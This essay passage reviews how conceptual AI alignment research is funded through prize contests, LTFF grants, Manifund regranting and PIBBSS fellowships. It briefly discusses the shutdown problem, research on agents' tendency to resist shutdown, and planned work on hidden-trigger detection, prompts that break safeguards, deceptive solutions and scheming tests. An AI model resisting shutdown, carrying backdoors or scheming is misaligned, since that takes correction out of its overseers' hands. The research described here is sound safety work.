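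The organizers asked for proposals of about 500 words that could solve a problem, define it better or "suggest other ways to make progress." They had no equivalent of ARC's list of counterexamples, and relied on the judges to recognize a good proposal. Critics in the comments objected to the judges. One found that the four had only one first-authored paper at a top machine learning conference between them, and expected mainstream researchers to conclude that the alignment community could not find one senior scientist willing to take part. A researcher who had worked on the shutdown problem for years thought that two of the judges held the minority view that only a scientific revolution could solve alignment, and wondered how less radical proposals would fare. The same researcher considered the technical side of the shutdown problem mostly solved already. The organizers replied that very few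 people had thought seriously about these problems, and that nobody had defined them well enough to score answers precisely.

Akash (2023) reported in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards research contest* that seven of 118 submissions won final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. These added up to $61,000, and honorable mentions of $1,000 each brought the total to roughly $66,000. In some cases the judges rewarded understanding more than answers. Thane Ruthenis, who had also won an ELK prize, received $11,000 for a mathematical framework about how training can instill the wrong goal. John Wentworth, one of the judges, did not find the proposal itself particularly promising but praised Ruthenis's grasp of the problem. Another prize went to an empirical paper that used language models to write 154 sets of test questions for other models. Its authors would presumably have written it without the prize.

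The two largest shutdown prizes went to work that other people could check. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two reasonable rules for an agent contradict each other. The first is that if two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected utility, meaning the one that better serves its ordinary goals. The second is that if one action is better than another in the case where shutdown happens, and also in the case where it does not, the agent should prefer it. An agent that follows the second rule has no reason to pay to make shutdown more or less likely. The following numbers, for example, bring the rules into conflict:

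| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 10% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 90% | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The agent prefers A to B under the second rule, because A is better by 1 in both cases. It prefers B to C under the first rule, because B and C carry the same chance of shutdown and 9 is more than 4. It then prefers C to D under the second rule and D to A under the first. These preferences form a cycle, so no consistent agent can follow both rules. Nate Soares, another judge, expected the result to help in examining proposed solutions, because each must break one of the rules.

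The philosopher Elliott Thornley won the top prize of $16,000 for theorems about why useful agents tend to either resist or seek shutdown, and for a possible solution. Standard theory assumes that an agent can compare any two options, so if it is indifferent between them, a small improvement to one will make it prefer that one. Thornley proposed training agents that cannot compare outcomes in which shutdown comes at different times, so that a small improvement to one outcome would not make them prefer it. Such agents would have no reason to spend resources on changing when they are shut down. Thornley later published the theorems in a philosophy journal and, with colleagues, trained simple agents to behave this way.

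Jan Betley, who received an honorable mention in the shutdown contest, moved to empirical work and led the 2025 experiment on insecure code. Ryan Carey kept working on shutdown for years. Carey won $2,500 for work on it in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize, and announced a conference paper on it in a 2023 comment under Akash's post. The paper argued that the usual goal for systems meant to accept shutdown was not quite the right one for guaranteeing safety.

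### Theory prizes since 2022

Kosoy, who had won the AI Alignment Prize with an essay, offered a prize in September 2022 for work that built on that essay. ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, put up $50,000 for the best contribution to the learning-theoretic agenda by October 2023. The criteria were even stricter than ARC's. An entry had to contain either a new theorem that was difficult to prove or an unexpected new definition with many natural properties. Four judges would each score the finalists from 0 to 4, and a winner needed at least 12 of the 16 points. Kosoy's main aim for the prize was to hire people who could work with little guidance.

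One person entered, and ALTER kept the money because the entry was not good enough. A year's notice, a large prize and a fairly clear standard did not make up for how much mathematics entrants had to learn first, with no pay for their time if they failed. ELK entrants, by contrast, needed only a rough idea of how neural networks learn and could finish in a week of evenings.

| Contest | Entries | Winners or prizes | Paid out | Average per entry | Largest award | Most on offer |
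|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | 99 | 17 | $60,000 | $606 | $7,500 | Varied by round |
| ELK contest, 2022 | 197 | 32, plus 24 mentions | $274,000 | $1,390 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–2023 | 118 | 7, plus mentions | About $66,000 | About $560 | $16,000 | $100,000 |
| Learning-theoretic prize, 2022–2023 | 1 | 0 | $0 | $0 | None | $50,000 |

In 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research group, looked into a much larger prize, of up to $1 billion. Its preliminary analysis, about 16 hours of work by one person, put the cost at around $5,700 per hour of research if the prize went reasonably well, or $570 if a $100 million prize attracted as much interest. Even the lower figure is about ten times the estimate for the ELK contest. The author advised against an enormous prize for theory, noting that successful prizes had often dealt with engineering problems,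 where everyone can see whether a solution works. The author thought outsiders would be reluctant to enter if winning meant convincing five alignment researchers that a proposal would work.

At the end of 2023, OpenAI also dropped a plan for more than $2 million in prizes and moved the money to a grant program, according to a note on a talk by Burns (2023), *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

ARC returned to prizes in 2026 with a task that a computer can score. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invited people to improve on ARC's methods for predicting the behavior of simple neural networks with random weights. The usual way to estimate such a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and take the mean. Entrants tried to do better by using the network's weights, within a fixed limit on computation. A public leaderboard ranked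 them by the size of their errors. A second round of prizes in June brought the total above $150,000, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). The last phase closed to entries on October 17.

The task comes from the same research program as ELK, but ARC's researchers no longer need to invent a counterexample for each entry. However, someone can climb the leaderboard without learning anything about why networks behave as they do, for instance by tuning a program until its errors shrink. ARC therefore set aside $30,000 for the methods that most improve understanding (Alignment Research Center, *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, 2026). It told entrants that it was less interested in finely tuned constants and opaque code optimized by language models. ARC's researchers award that money at their discretion after reading the entrants' explanations.

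## Grants to individual researchers

Unlike a prize, a stipend grant supports researchers while they work, which helps anyone who needs months just to find the right question. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers estimate in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* that the fund made more small grants in the year to March 2023 than any other funder with similar aims.

### How the LTFF decided

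At first the LTFF's managers took applications in rounds, about three a year with roughly 50 applications each. In the round covered by the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), they voted separately and then talked until they agreed on a list. The manager who most wanted a grant usually wrote the public explanation for it. The fund gave $875,150 to 21 grantees in that round, $415,697 to 13 in the round covered by its *August 2019* (2019), and $1,650,795 to 27 in the round that EA Funds reported in May 2021. Only some of this money went to conceptual research. The April 2019 grantees also included a forecasting website, a biosecurity meeting and a YouTube channel.

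By 2023 the managers had a more formal procedure. One manager, the principal investigator, studied each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Others could add scores, and the grant went ahead if the average passed a threshold. In the year to March 2023 they received 878 applications and made 263 grants, averaging $34,600. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the median wait for an answer as 29 days. Most of the stipends it lists ran for three to twelve months.

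Averaging the managers' scores makes it hard for one enthusiastic manager to get a grant approved. If one manager gives a proposal a 5 and two others give it a 1, the average is 2.33. That would have passed the threshold of 2.0 used until November 2022, but not the later thresholds of 2.5 and 2.9. Reviewers of conceptual research can easily disagree this much.

The managers also had to decide what a researcher's time was worth. Oliver Habryka's rule of thumb was to pay 30 percent less than industry would. Much lower pay would send good people into industry, while higher pay might attract people who wanted a grant because nobody would supervise them closely or expect much visible progress. The second risk is greatest for illegible research, where an outsider can't easily tell slow progress from none. Adam Gleave, another manager, was keen to pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's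 time, leaned toward paying $100, and leaned against paying $200, though he would go four times higher or lower depending on the person. The ELK contest paid about $56 an hour, close to the rate Gleave was keen to pay.

### Judging people instead of plans

The managers often could not judge the research, and said so. In the round after August 2019, they gave Daniel Demski $30,000 for agent foundations. Textbook decision theory starts with an agent that already has probabilities and values. Demski and his collaborators tried to derive both from the agent's preferences among its actions in each possible world. Habryka explained the grant without assessing the mathematics. He wrote that Demski had developed "some research directions that multiple researchers I contacted were excited about" at summer programs, and that people at MIRI spoke well of him.

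Alex Turner received his first grant, $30,000, in April 2019, when he was a doctoral student working on impact measures, which are mathematical ways to limit how much an agent changes its surroundings while it pursues a goal. Habryka thought this work was very unlikely to solve the core problems of alignment, and knew other researchers who agreed. He recommended the grant anyway, partly because Turner had taught himself the necessary mathematics in public, asked for criticism early, and quickly produced something new. Habryka wanted readers to take the grant "only as an endorsement of the higher-level process." He also said he would probably not have recommended it if researchers he trusted had not been excited about the work.

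Four years later Habryka was still skeptical of the problems Turner chose, but he ranked the grants to Turner among the LTFF's best in recent years. Turner kept finding more than Habryka expected in directions he had thought fruitless. This seems a good reason to fund someone, since funders who back only ideas they already believe in will rarely discover their mistakes.

Habryka had even less basis for judging the work of Vanessa Kosoy, whose learning-theoretic agenda is among the most technical in the field. In 2023 the LTFF gave Kosoy $100,000, half of a two-year stipend, and MIRI paid the other half. "My model of the quality of Vanessa's work is primarily indirect," Habryka wrote. He had found nobody who could explain the work to him fairly simply, so he relied on references and on Kosoy's comments in other discussions.

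Other managers relied on conversations with applicants. In April 2019 Alex Zhu recommended three grants of $30,000 each for "deconfusion" research, which tries to replace vague ideas about AI safety with clear ones. Zhu gave almost the same reasons for each grant, saying that the research direction was promising and that Zhu learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked with the recipient. One of the three recipients had founded a company with Zhu. In August Zhu recommended $20,000 for Alexander Siegenfeld, a friend since their student days, and disclosed the friendship.

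MIRI comes up in nearly all these decisions. Its researchers were to assess the work of Zhu's three grantees and of Siegenfeld, and they vouched for Demski. When Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI, argued for John Wentworth's grant in 2021, he cited the enthusiasm of two MIRI colleagues and called MIRI researchers a good group to ask about agent foundations. They probably were, since few other people understood the subject. But the LTFF's managers were often relaying one small organization's opinion, and their procedure had no way to detect whether MIRI was wrong about which questions mattered.

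Hubinger also argued that people who had already done good work should have "a sort of tenure," so that they felt free to pursue ideas others did not find exciting. Unlike university tenure, however, these grants came up for renewal every year.

### What became of the early grants

In 2021 Nuño Sempere checked how the grantees from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds had done, after they had had at least two years to produce something. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* describes his quick method, which was to search Google, LessWrong and a related forum for each grantee, follow up on a few, and judge the results against expectations. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a possible conflict of interest.

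| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, met or beat expectations. The true rate is between 48 percent, if the six grants with unknown outcomes all failed, and 74 percent, if they all succeeded. Measured by money, the range is wider, from 41 to 76 percent, because the grants Sempere could find least about were larger than average. His own estimate of the success rate was 30 to 40 percent, which he found a little disappointing but thought might be about right for a fund that takes risks.

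The grants with unknown outcomes are the most interesting for conceptual research. Sempere at first assumed that a grantee with no online trace had produced nothing. When he followed up on some of them, he found that they had produced work, but it was illegible, unpublished or hard to find. A hurried evaluator would have marked them down for the form of their output. Sempere also noticed that grantees seemed to do much better when they already had experience of what they proposed to do. Selecting for that experience favors people who can afford to work for free first.

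His figures don't show how well conceptual grants did compared with others. He kept the individual ratings private to spare the grantees, and the two examples he published concern the YouTube channel and a community center in Moscow. He also measured grants against expectations, so a modest project could score higher than an ambitious one.

### Five careers

Some conceptual grantees are easy to track for longer. Wentworth received $30,000 in the same round as Demski, $35,000 in 2021, and $180,000 for a year's work in September 2022. His main idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that very different minds, including AI systems, would sort the world into much the same concepts that people use. If so, researchers might be able to find human concepts inside a model. The grants paid first for a theory of abstraction, then for tools to test the hypothesis, and then for applications. Wentworth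 had promised a tight feedback loop from the start, so the shift toward applications looks more like his original plan than a retreat from theory. He also received a grant in SFF's 2025 round.

Kosoy also kept working when MIRI closed its agent foundations team, continuing the learning-theoretic agenda at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, which also received funding in that round.

Turner first received three grants of $30,000 for theory and a $31,500 supplement to a fellowship. He then changed direction, and in 2023 he and four colleagues received $115,411 for work on steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's internal activity while it runs to change what it writes. Anyone with access to the model can check whether they work. A month later, the LTFF approved another $220,000 for Turner for a year of research, partly on the inner workings of trained agents.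 He later joined Google DeepMind. The larger sums are not proof that the LTFF valued experiments more, because Turner had finished his doctorate by then and stipends had risen generally. But Habryka was more excited about the steering vectors than about the theorems. He regretted that Turner had presented the theorems so formally, because readers kept thinking they proved more than they did, and he thought Turner regretted it too.

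Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel received $30,000 in August 2019 for about a year and a half of work on self-reference, using abstract branches of mathematics. By 2023 he was part of the team that became Timaeus, which tests a mathematical theory on real neural networks.

In 2021 the LTFF gave Adam Shimi, who had a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing, $60,000 to spend a year on alignment, partly to define what it means for a system to have goals. Gleave set a high bar for long independent projects because he thought few people are productive alone. He made an exception for Shimi, who had research experience, spoke with Hubinger for about an hour a week and was looking for a permanent position. Shimi found one at Conjecture, where he tried to bring other people into conceptual research. He later moved from research into public advocacy about the dangers of AI.

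Two of the five still do conceptual research, two moved toward experiments, and one left research. The five are not a fair sample, since people who quietly gave up are harder to trace. We also can't tell from their careers what the grants caused, because Wentworth and Kosoy might well have found other support, though perhaps after a gap.

### Research that takes longer than a grant

A researcher with a six-month stipend who wants to avoid a gap in funding has to apply again after about four or five months, given the usual wait for an answer. The managers then see only those few months of new work, which may be enough for an experiment. But a researcher working on a theory that needs years will mostly have unfinished definitions and failed attempts to show.

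The risk also adds up. Suppose a project needs five years and every renewal has a 90 percent chance of success, independent of the others. With six-month grants, the researcher needs nine renewals in a row:

0.9⁹ ≈ 39 percent

A researcher has a 66 percent chance of getting through with one-year grants and an 81 percent chance with two-year grants like Kosoy's. The assumed approval rate of 90 percent is generous. The LTFF approved 37 percent of all applications between January 2022 and April 2023, although people it had funded before presumably did better.

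Renewal could be fairly easy for people the managers trusted. When Turner applied in 2021, Habryka didn't investigate much further, because he had studied the two earlier applications in detail. Turner received six grants in four years this way. Newer researchers had no such record. Between February and April 2023, the LTFF gave Tamsin Leake $30,000 for six months of agent foundations and formal alignment research, Matt MacDermott $24,000 for three months of agent foundations, and Alfred Harwood $11,000 for six months on decision theory and related mathematics. A newer researcher on a short grant has a strong reason to choose a question that will yield something by the next deadline.

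Renewals also depended on the LTFF's own income. When money ran short at the end of 2022, the fund's managers raised the threshold for funding, which they estimated would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants they had made earlier that year. To show donors the effect, they invented examples based on real applications. In one, a computer scientist with a doctorate asks for $85,000 to move into agent foundations for a year, after an earlier grant to study machine learning had led to no substantial results. The LTFF would have funded this person under a threshold of 2.0 but not under 2.5.

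Habryka thought the LTFF should support larger projects only until they had enough traction for bigger funders to evaluate them, though he was willing to support very small organizations for longer. Leaving larger projects to bigger funders works if research becomes easier to judge as it matures. Research that is hard for outsiders to judge may never reach that point, which would leave the researcher dependent on small grants.

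### Regranting

With regranting, one person can approve a project without persuading a committee. A proposal that reviewers scored 5, 1 and 1 would be funded if the reviewer who gave it the 5 had a budget. The FTX Future Fund introduced this model before FTX collapsed, and Manifund adopted it in 2023 with 14 regrantors, who had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. An anonymous donor supplied $1.5 million of the roughly $2 million total. Regrantors choose projects and explain their choices publicly, and Manifund's staff check only that each grant is legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission.

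Regranting therefore depends heavily on who gets a budget. At the launch, a commenter objected that one went to Rachel Weinberg, who had little grantmaking experience, worked on the site and was married to its founder, Austin Chen. Chen replied that he and Weinberg needed to make grants to build a good site for other grantmakers, and he invited readers to judge her choices. Manifund's later advice was to choose regrantors with good taste and the time to look for projects, and to "fund people, not projects." The LTFF's managers had come to much the same view.

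Regrantors are free to back unusual ideas, but they do not necessarily use that freedom. In *some fun lessons i learned as a junior regrantor*, Joel Becker, one of the first group, explained that he tried to avoid grants that required him to judge between alignment agendas. He thought other funders were better placed to do that, and looked for projects they would otherwise overlook. This was sensible for someone who claimed no deep expertise in any one area, but most conceptual proposals require that judgment. Becker also found that a share of a $50,000 budget was too small for the opportunities he had hoped to hear about, such as a talented person who wanted to start an organization.

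In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, according to Manifund (2026). Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists all 146 grants of that program. Two projects clearly count as conceptual alignment research:

- Three regrantors gave $80,000 for research on acausal interactions, meaning how an AI system should act toward agents it cannot communicate with but whose decisions are linked to its own. Thomas Larsen, who gave half, wrote that he had asked several people he trusted and heard only good things.
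- Larsen also gave $40,000 to *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, the agenda of Thane Ruthenis, who had won prizes in both the ELK contest and the AI Alignment Awards.

The two alignment projects together received about 6 percent of the money. Including a fellowship program, a residency, two seminar series and a project on virtue ethics and AI training brings the share to about 9 percent. The largest recipient, Forethought, studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. It received $365,000, three times as much as the two alignment projects combined. Its work is also mostly argument, so these regrantors were willing to fund research without experiments, but they put far more of the money into strategy than into theories of alignment.

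### The first money for Timaeus

Manifund's best-known grant went to a team that combined theory and experiment. In 2023 Jesse Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden proposed to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training. They suspected that much of this structure appears in fairly sudden shifts, called phase transitions after changes like water turning to ice. If so, researchers might be able to detect when a model acquires a new ability or tendency, and trace it to a part of the network. The idea was based on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Murfet had suggested applying to alignment.

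In their Manifund proposal, the team asked for six months of funding to find out whether the approach was viable. They planned to look for the shifts in small, well-understood models and compare what formed at each shift with the structure in the finished model. They measured their output in papers. No other funding was certain yet.

The regrantors Hubinger, Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd gave a total of $143,200, with Hubinger giving the most. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland, so he knew things about him that a donor could not have learned from the proposal. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025) adds that Kosoy and Wentworth endorsed the agenda. The LTFF had supported both of them for years, and they were now helping others to judge new work.

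The team launched Timaeus that October, and it received $455,000 from SFF later that fall. Hoogland believed that the regrantors' public support played a significant part in this. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review for Manifund, thought that Timaeus would probably have received the later money anyway, and that the main benefit of the regrants was letting it start several months sooner and with more security.

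The agenda already had a built-in test, and the team's next request to Manifund was more practical still. Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* proposed applying the team's research to "immediate, real-world safety concerns" and eventually developing new ways of testing models. The team asked for $670,000 and received $80,680. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about what happened to the four planned projects. The team never built its detector for hidden triggers in models, though someone else independently completed a similar project. It also dropped a study of how long prompts can break a model's safeguards. Ideas from the planned tests went into a later paper with other funding. The fourth project, on whether training favors simple but deceptive solutions, led to a conceptual position paper and later to experiments.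 By then, grants from Coefficient Giving, SFF and the UK's AI Security Institute were paying for most of the work.

### Was it a 53-fold return?

In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, the organization that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund (2026) then asked what the 2023 grant would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup and its donors investors. Manifund credited Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divided this by the $599,700 that Timaeus had raised in 2023:

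$160,000,000 × 20% ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

At that rate the $143,200 would have grown to $7.6 million. Manifund concluded that this grant alone would more than pay back the $5.2 million it had budgeted for regranting since 2023.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Manifund chose 20 percent as a cautious estimate of Timaeus's share of the credit, since about half of Resolution's founding team seemed to come from Timaeus. If that share is below about 14 percent, the grant no longer covers the program's budget.

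Manifund also assumed that Timaeus sold the same share of itself to donors every year. In a real startup, new shares reduce the stake of earlier investors. If Timaeus had sold 20 percent of itself in new shares each year, the 2023 donors would have kept only 0.8³, or 51 percent, of their original stake after the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Their return would fall from 53-fold to about 27-fold, and the $143,200 would be worth $3.9 million, which is less than the program's budget.

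A bigger problem is that the return treats a grant like the sale price of a startup. When someone buys a startup, the price reflects the profit they expect to make from it. A grant to a research organization is a cost, paid for work the researchers have yet to do. By this measure, the same discoveries would look more valuable if they were more expensive to make. The $160 million also reflects the judgment of one funder, Coefficient Giving, rather than a market of competing buyers, and Timaeus was only one part of the new organization being funded.

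The figure mainly shows that four regrantors were early to back people whom a much larger funder later wanted to support. That skill is useful if the larger funder judges well. But the figure is a poor test of how well regrantors fund illegible research, because a regrantor who had backed a brilliant but obscure theorist in 2023 would show no return.

The calculation also doesn't subtract what would have happened without Manifund. If Richardson is right that SFF would probably have funded Timaeus anyway, the regrantors gave it a head start of several months. Manifund argues that even three months could matter a lot when AI is advancing so fast. That may be true, but it is a different claim from saying that the grants produced a quarter of everything that followed.

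Manifund's other evidence is a list of its best grants, ranked with help from an AI system. Besides Timaeus, the list includes research on AI consciousness, tools for studying the inside of models, a test of dangerous knowledge, a newsletter on China, and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. None of these is conceptual alignment research in the strict sense. Manifund defends such a list by arguing that a few big successes can justify a whole program. This argument has some force, because failed grants usually lose no more than the money spent on them. But the list doesn't show how often regrantors choose well. Finding that out would require counting the disappointments too, as Sempere did for the LTFF, across all 201 projects that regrantors have supported. Richardson did discuss three regrants, totaling $550,000, that seemed a poor fit for the program. The complaints were mostly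 that the recipients were established or already had other funders, or that a regrantor had funded his own organization, not that the work had failed.

Readers of Manifund's calculation suggested turning it into a real incentive. Small funders often hold back in the hope that a larger one will pay, so a large funder could repay whoever first supported a successful project. SFF already does something similar with its speculation grants. Selected people can fund a project before the main round, and SFF restores their budgets if the main round also supports it. This rewards acting quickly and predicting what the later panel will like. It also gives early funders another reason not to support research that the panel cannot follow.

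## Fellowships and incubators

Grants to individuals go to people who already know what they want to work on, while fellowships and incubators try to produce such people. A fellowship brings researchers into the field for a few months, usually with a mentor. An incubator helps newcomers develop their own research agendas. When the program ends, a participant may need to find another funder for the next three years with only three months of work to show.

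### Learning from brains and ant colonies

Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) in 2021, and it has run a fellowship since 2022. The AI systems that worry alignment researchers most do not exist yet, so researchers have to study stand-ins, and today's AI models are only one kind. Brains, ant colonies and markets also process information and pursue something like goals, and scientists have studied them for much longer. The founders thought these scientists could contribute ideas that people trained in computer science lacked, as long as everyone remembered where the comparison with AI did not hold.

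Matthew Lutz, a 2023 PIBBSS fellow, had studied how army ants behave as a group. During the fellowship, Lutz ran experiments to find out what unexpected abilities might appear in a group of language models but not in a single, more powerful one.

In the first year 121 people applied, according to PIBBSS. The organizers gave about 60 of them a trial task, interviewed about 40 and accepted 20. Roughly five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and three from biology. Sixteen of the 20 had never taken part in technical discussions of AI risk, so the program began with six weeks of shared reading. The fellows then spent 12 weeks on a project, with a stipend of $3,000 a month. Fourteen alignment researchers served as mentors.

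In later years, alumni, mentors and others who knew the program well read the applications first, and the mentors made the final choice. An applicant who passed the first reading therefore needed only one mentor who wanted to work on the project, much as a regrant needs only one person with a budget to approve it.

### Conceptual projects did best at first

The organizers judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows in 2022 made interesting progress on promising research. They believed the program had a significant counterfactual effect on 12 fellows, because many of them had little or no previous contact with alignment. Of the 10 mentors who answered a survey, 8 thought mentoring was at least as good a use of their time as what they would have done instead.

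The main disappointment was how little the fellows had written by the end. When a reader asked why the organizers had praised several projects without linking to them, the organizers replied that much of the work was unpublished. Some teams were still working, some had sent papers to academic venues, some worried that their results might be dangerous to share, and some had mainly wanted to inform their mentor's research. The organizers also blamed academic incentives, which led fellows to wait until they had a paper when a forum post would have let others respond sooner. An outside funder would have had trouble telling the productive fellows from the rest.

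Nine of the 18 projects dealt with the foundations of intelligent systems. Four were on agent foundations, three on complex systems, and two on the nature of minds, including digital ones. This group made valuable progress most consistently, though only about half of its projects gained momentum. Five other projects tried to use ideas from other sciences to understand modern machine learning. Their results varied more, their mentors were less enthusiastic, and most of the successful ones belonged to fellows who already knew some machine learning.

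The organizers explained that a philosopher who works on decision theory and a researcher in agent foundations already share most of their vocabulary. A biologist who wants to explain a neural network's training in terms of evolution must first work out what in the network corresponds to a gene or an organism, and nobody has a settled answer. But the organizers noted that the conceptual projects would help alignment mostly indirectly, by improving people's foresight about AI systems or informing later research.

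Ammann and Dušan Nešić, who ran the 2023 fellowship, asked each fellow for three written reports, brought all 18 fellows together in Prague for six weeks, and ended the program with a public symposium. These fellows averaged about three more years of research experience than the first cohort, and the organizers were considerably happier with their work.

One of the most theoretical projects was Martín Soto's, on updateless decision-making. An ordinary agent revises its plans when it learns something new, whereas an updateless agent does what it would have committed to beforehand. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask the agent for $100. On tails, they pay the agent $10,000, but only if they predict that it would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, an ordinary agent has no reason to pay, so it never receives the $10,000 either. If the predictions are accurate,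 an agent committed to paying can expect, per toss:

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

Soto looked for an algorithm that behaves this way when the agent is uncertain about mathematics it has not yet worked out, rather than about a coin. The resulting algorithm had many of the desired properties but lacked some important ones, and Soto drew general conclusions from this about which properties conflict. Soto's mentor was Abram Demski, who co-wrote the prize-winning series on embedded agency. Demski gave Soto a 20 percent chance to "clearly surpass everyone else in AI alignment before we all die."

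The fellowship also funded work outside alignment research. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, spent the summer of 2023 working out how courts could make AI developers pay for the risks they create. Weil proposed strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove negligence, and punitive damages to account for disasters too large to insure.

### Who paid, and for what

Open Philanthropy gave PIBBSS $239,000 in 2023, or about $13,300 for each of that year's 18 fellows. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave another $186,000 that year, according to a comment by Austin Chen of Manifund. In 2024, when money was short across the field, PIBBSS raised funds for the fellowship from SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and two smaller funders, but had to cut its closing retreat. The organizers later said they had underestimated how much a clean ending mattered.

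Open Philanthropy then made three grants totaling $1,686,290 in April 2025, seven times its 2023 contribution, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025). SFF also recommended just over $1 million that year. Open Philanthropy classed its support as capacity building, which aims to increase the number of capable people working on catastrophic risks. Its staff could therefore ask whether PIBBSS attracted and retained good people, which is much easier to judge than whether an algorithm like Soto's matters.

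Even so, PIBBSS usually had less than a year's funding, according to Gavin Leech, who had volunteered on its admissions team. Leech pointed out that its strategy depended on rare, long-term successes.

Fellowships are expensive per year of research. In a funding request, PIBBSS put the cost of one more fellow at $30,000 for three months, or $120,000 a year. The stipend was $9,000 of the $30,000, and the rest went to things like housing, events and support. Tamsin Leake's LTFF grant for agent foundations cost half as much per month. The extra money mostly pays for recruiting and introducing someone who might otherwise never have entered the field, so it achieves little if they leave when the fellowship ends.

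### The move toward current models

The 2024 cohort in London was smaller, with 12 fellows, one of them part-time and another a journalist. PIBBSS reported that 6 of 8 mentors rated the outcome of their projects 7 out of 10 or higher, and that 8 of 9 said they would likely want to mentor again. The mentors had helped choose the fellows and supervised them, so their ratings are weak evidence of quality.

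Theoretical work continued, with Magdalena Wache studying the mathematics of cause and effect between different levels of description and Mateusz Bagiński trying to clarify what drives a mind to achieve goals. But the organizers also reported more work with existing AI systems than in the year before. Aron Vallinder studied how cooperation evolves among language models, and Baram Sosis tried to measure what a model believes while it reasons. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied the features that researchers extract from a model's internal activity and found that they occur together in patterns, not independently. One mentor called some of the year's output "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp," the study of models' internal mechanisms. Soto's algorithm had too few similar papers to be ranked that way.

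Ammann had started to rethink the program in the summer of 2023. She was not entirely happy with its research output, and she had seen many theories that seemed compelling but never led to anything concrete. She thought researchers with only theory could not easily tell what to work on next or whether they were making progress. She still wanted ambitious research that began with theory, but with ways of testing it on real systems.

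Ammann described the goal with a readiness scale borrowed from engineering. PIBBSS would take ideas at levels 1 to 3 and develop them to levels 5 to 7, where there is enough evidence to convince other people. In effect, it would make illegible research legible and then hand it over to other funders. She thought empirical machine learning should make up roughly 10 to 15 percent of each cohort, and said she would start to worry above 20 percent. Vallinder, Sosis and Clarke alone made up a quarter of the 2024 cohort.

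By then Ammann had left to join ARIA, the British research agency, as she announced in *New Executive Team & Board*. Lucas Teixeira took over research at PIBBSS and Nešić took over operations, while Ammann stayed on the board.

In 2024, Ryan Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000, the minimum it had asked for, through Manifund. Kidd helps run MATS, a large program that pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers. Kidd valued PIBBSS as a home for basic research that might pay off if the mainstream plan fails, for example if AI systems cannot do alignment research safely, but worried that it might be turning toward mainstream work on the inner workings of models. Kidd wrote that this might bring in more money but would be a mistake, and that PIBBSS should "embrace the weird." Kidd also admitted to not knowing how to evaluate such research and preferred to leave that to experts, including those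 at PIBBSS.

One commenter doubted the premise of the grant, thinking that developers would probably go ahead with much easier methods even if researchers produced good agent foundations. Kidd answered with cases in which the theory would still matter, such as a long pause in AI progress or a need to check alignment research done by AI. The commenter found the second case the most persuasive argument for agent foundations.

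Teixeira replied for the leadership that the changes updated the founding vision rather than departing from it. PIBBSS had always wanted to learn about future AI from systems that already exist, and current models are arguably closer to future AI than brains or ant colonies are. Teixeira preferred quick tests on these models to the older approach of working from philosophy to mathematics and only then to engineering. But they did not want their own taste to determine the whole fellowship, and they thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's recent change of direction strengthened the case for hosting other kinds of work.

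Another commenter asked whether PIBBSS would admit someone like Darwin, Carnot or Shannon, who did not seem to rely on quick tests. Teixeira said it would, and doubted that Carnot or Shannon had worked without learning from the industry of their day.

The 2022 results give Kidd's view some support, since conceptual projects made the steadiest progress that year. But the organizers measured momentum soon after one summer, while Ammann was also thinking about what the projects led to later. A theory can gain momentum for three months without being tested. Funding may also have mattered, even if Ammann's reasons were purely scientific, because a funder who cannot judge a theory will ask for experiments, as will a director who wants to know whether it is making progress.

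### Simplex

PIBBSS's clearest success came from its affiliate program, a longer program for people ready to pursue their own research. At launch, it offered $5,000 a month for six months, with possible extensions to a year or more. PIBBSS hoped it would become a long-term home for some researchers. Affiliates wrote quarterly progress reports. PIBBSS first put the cost at $35,000 for six months, and later at $50,000.

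One affiliate was Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who had worked at Stanford. He and the physicist Paul Riechers applied computational mechanics to AI models. In this branch of physics, researchers study what an observer must keep track of to predict a process as well as possible.

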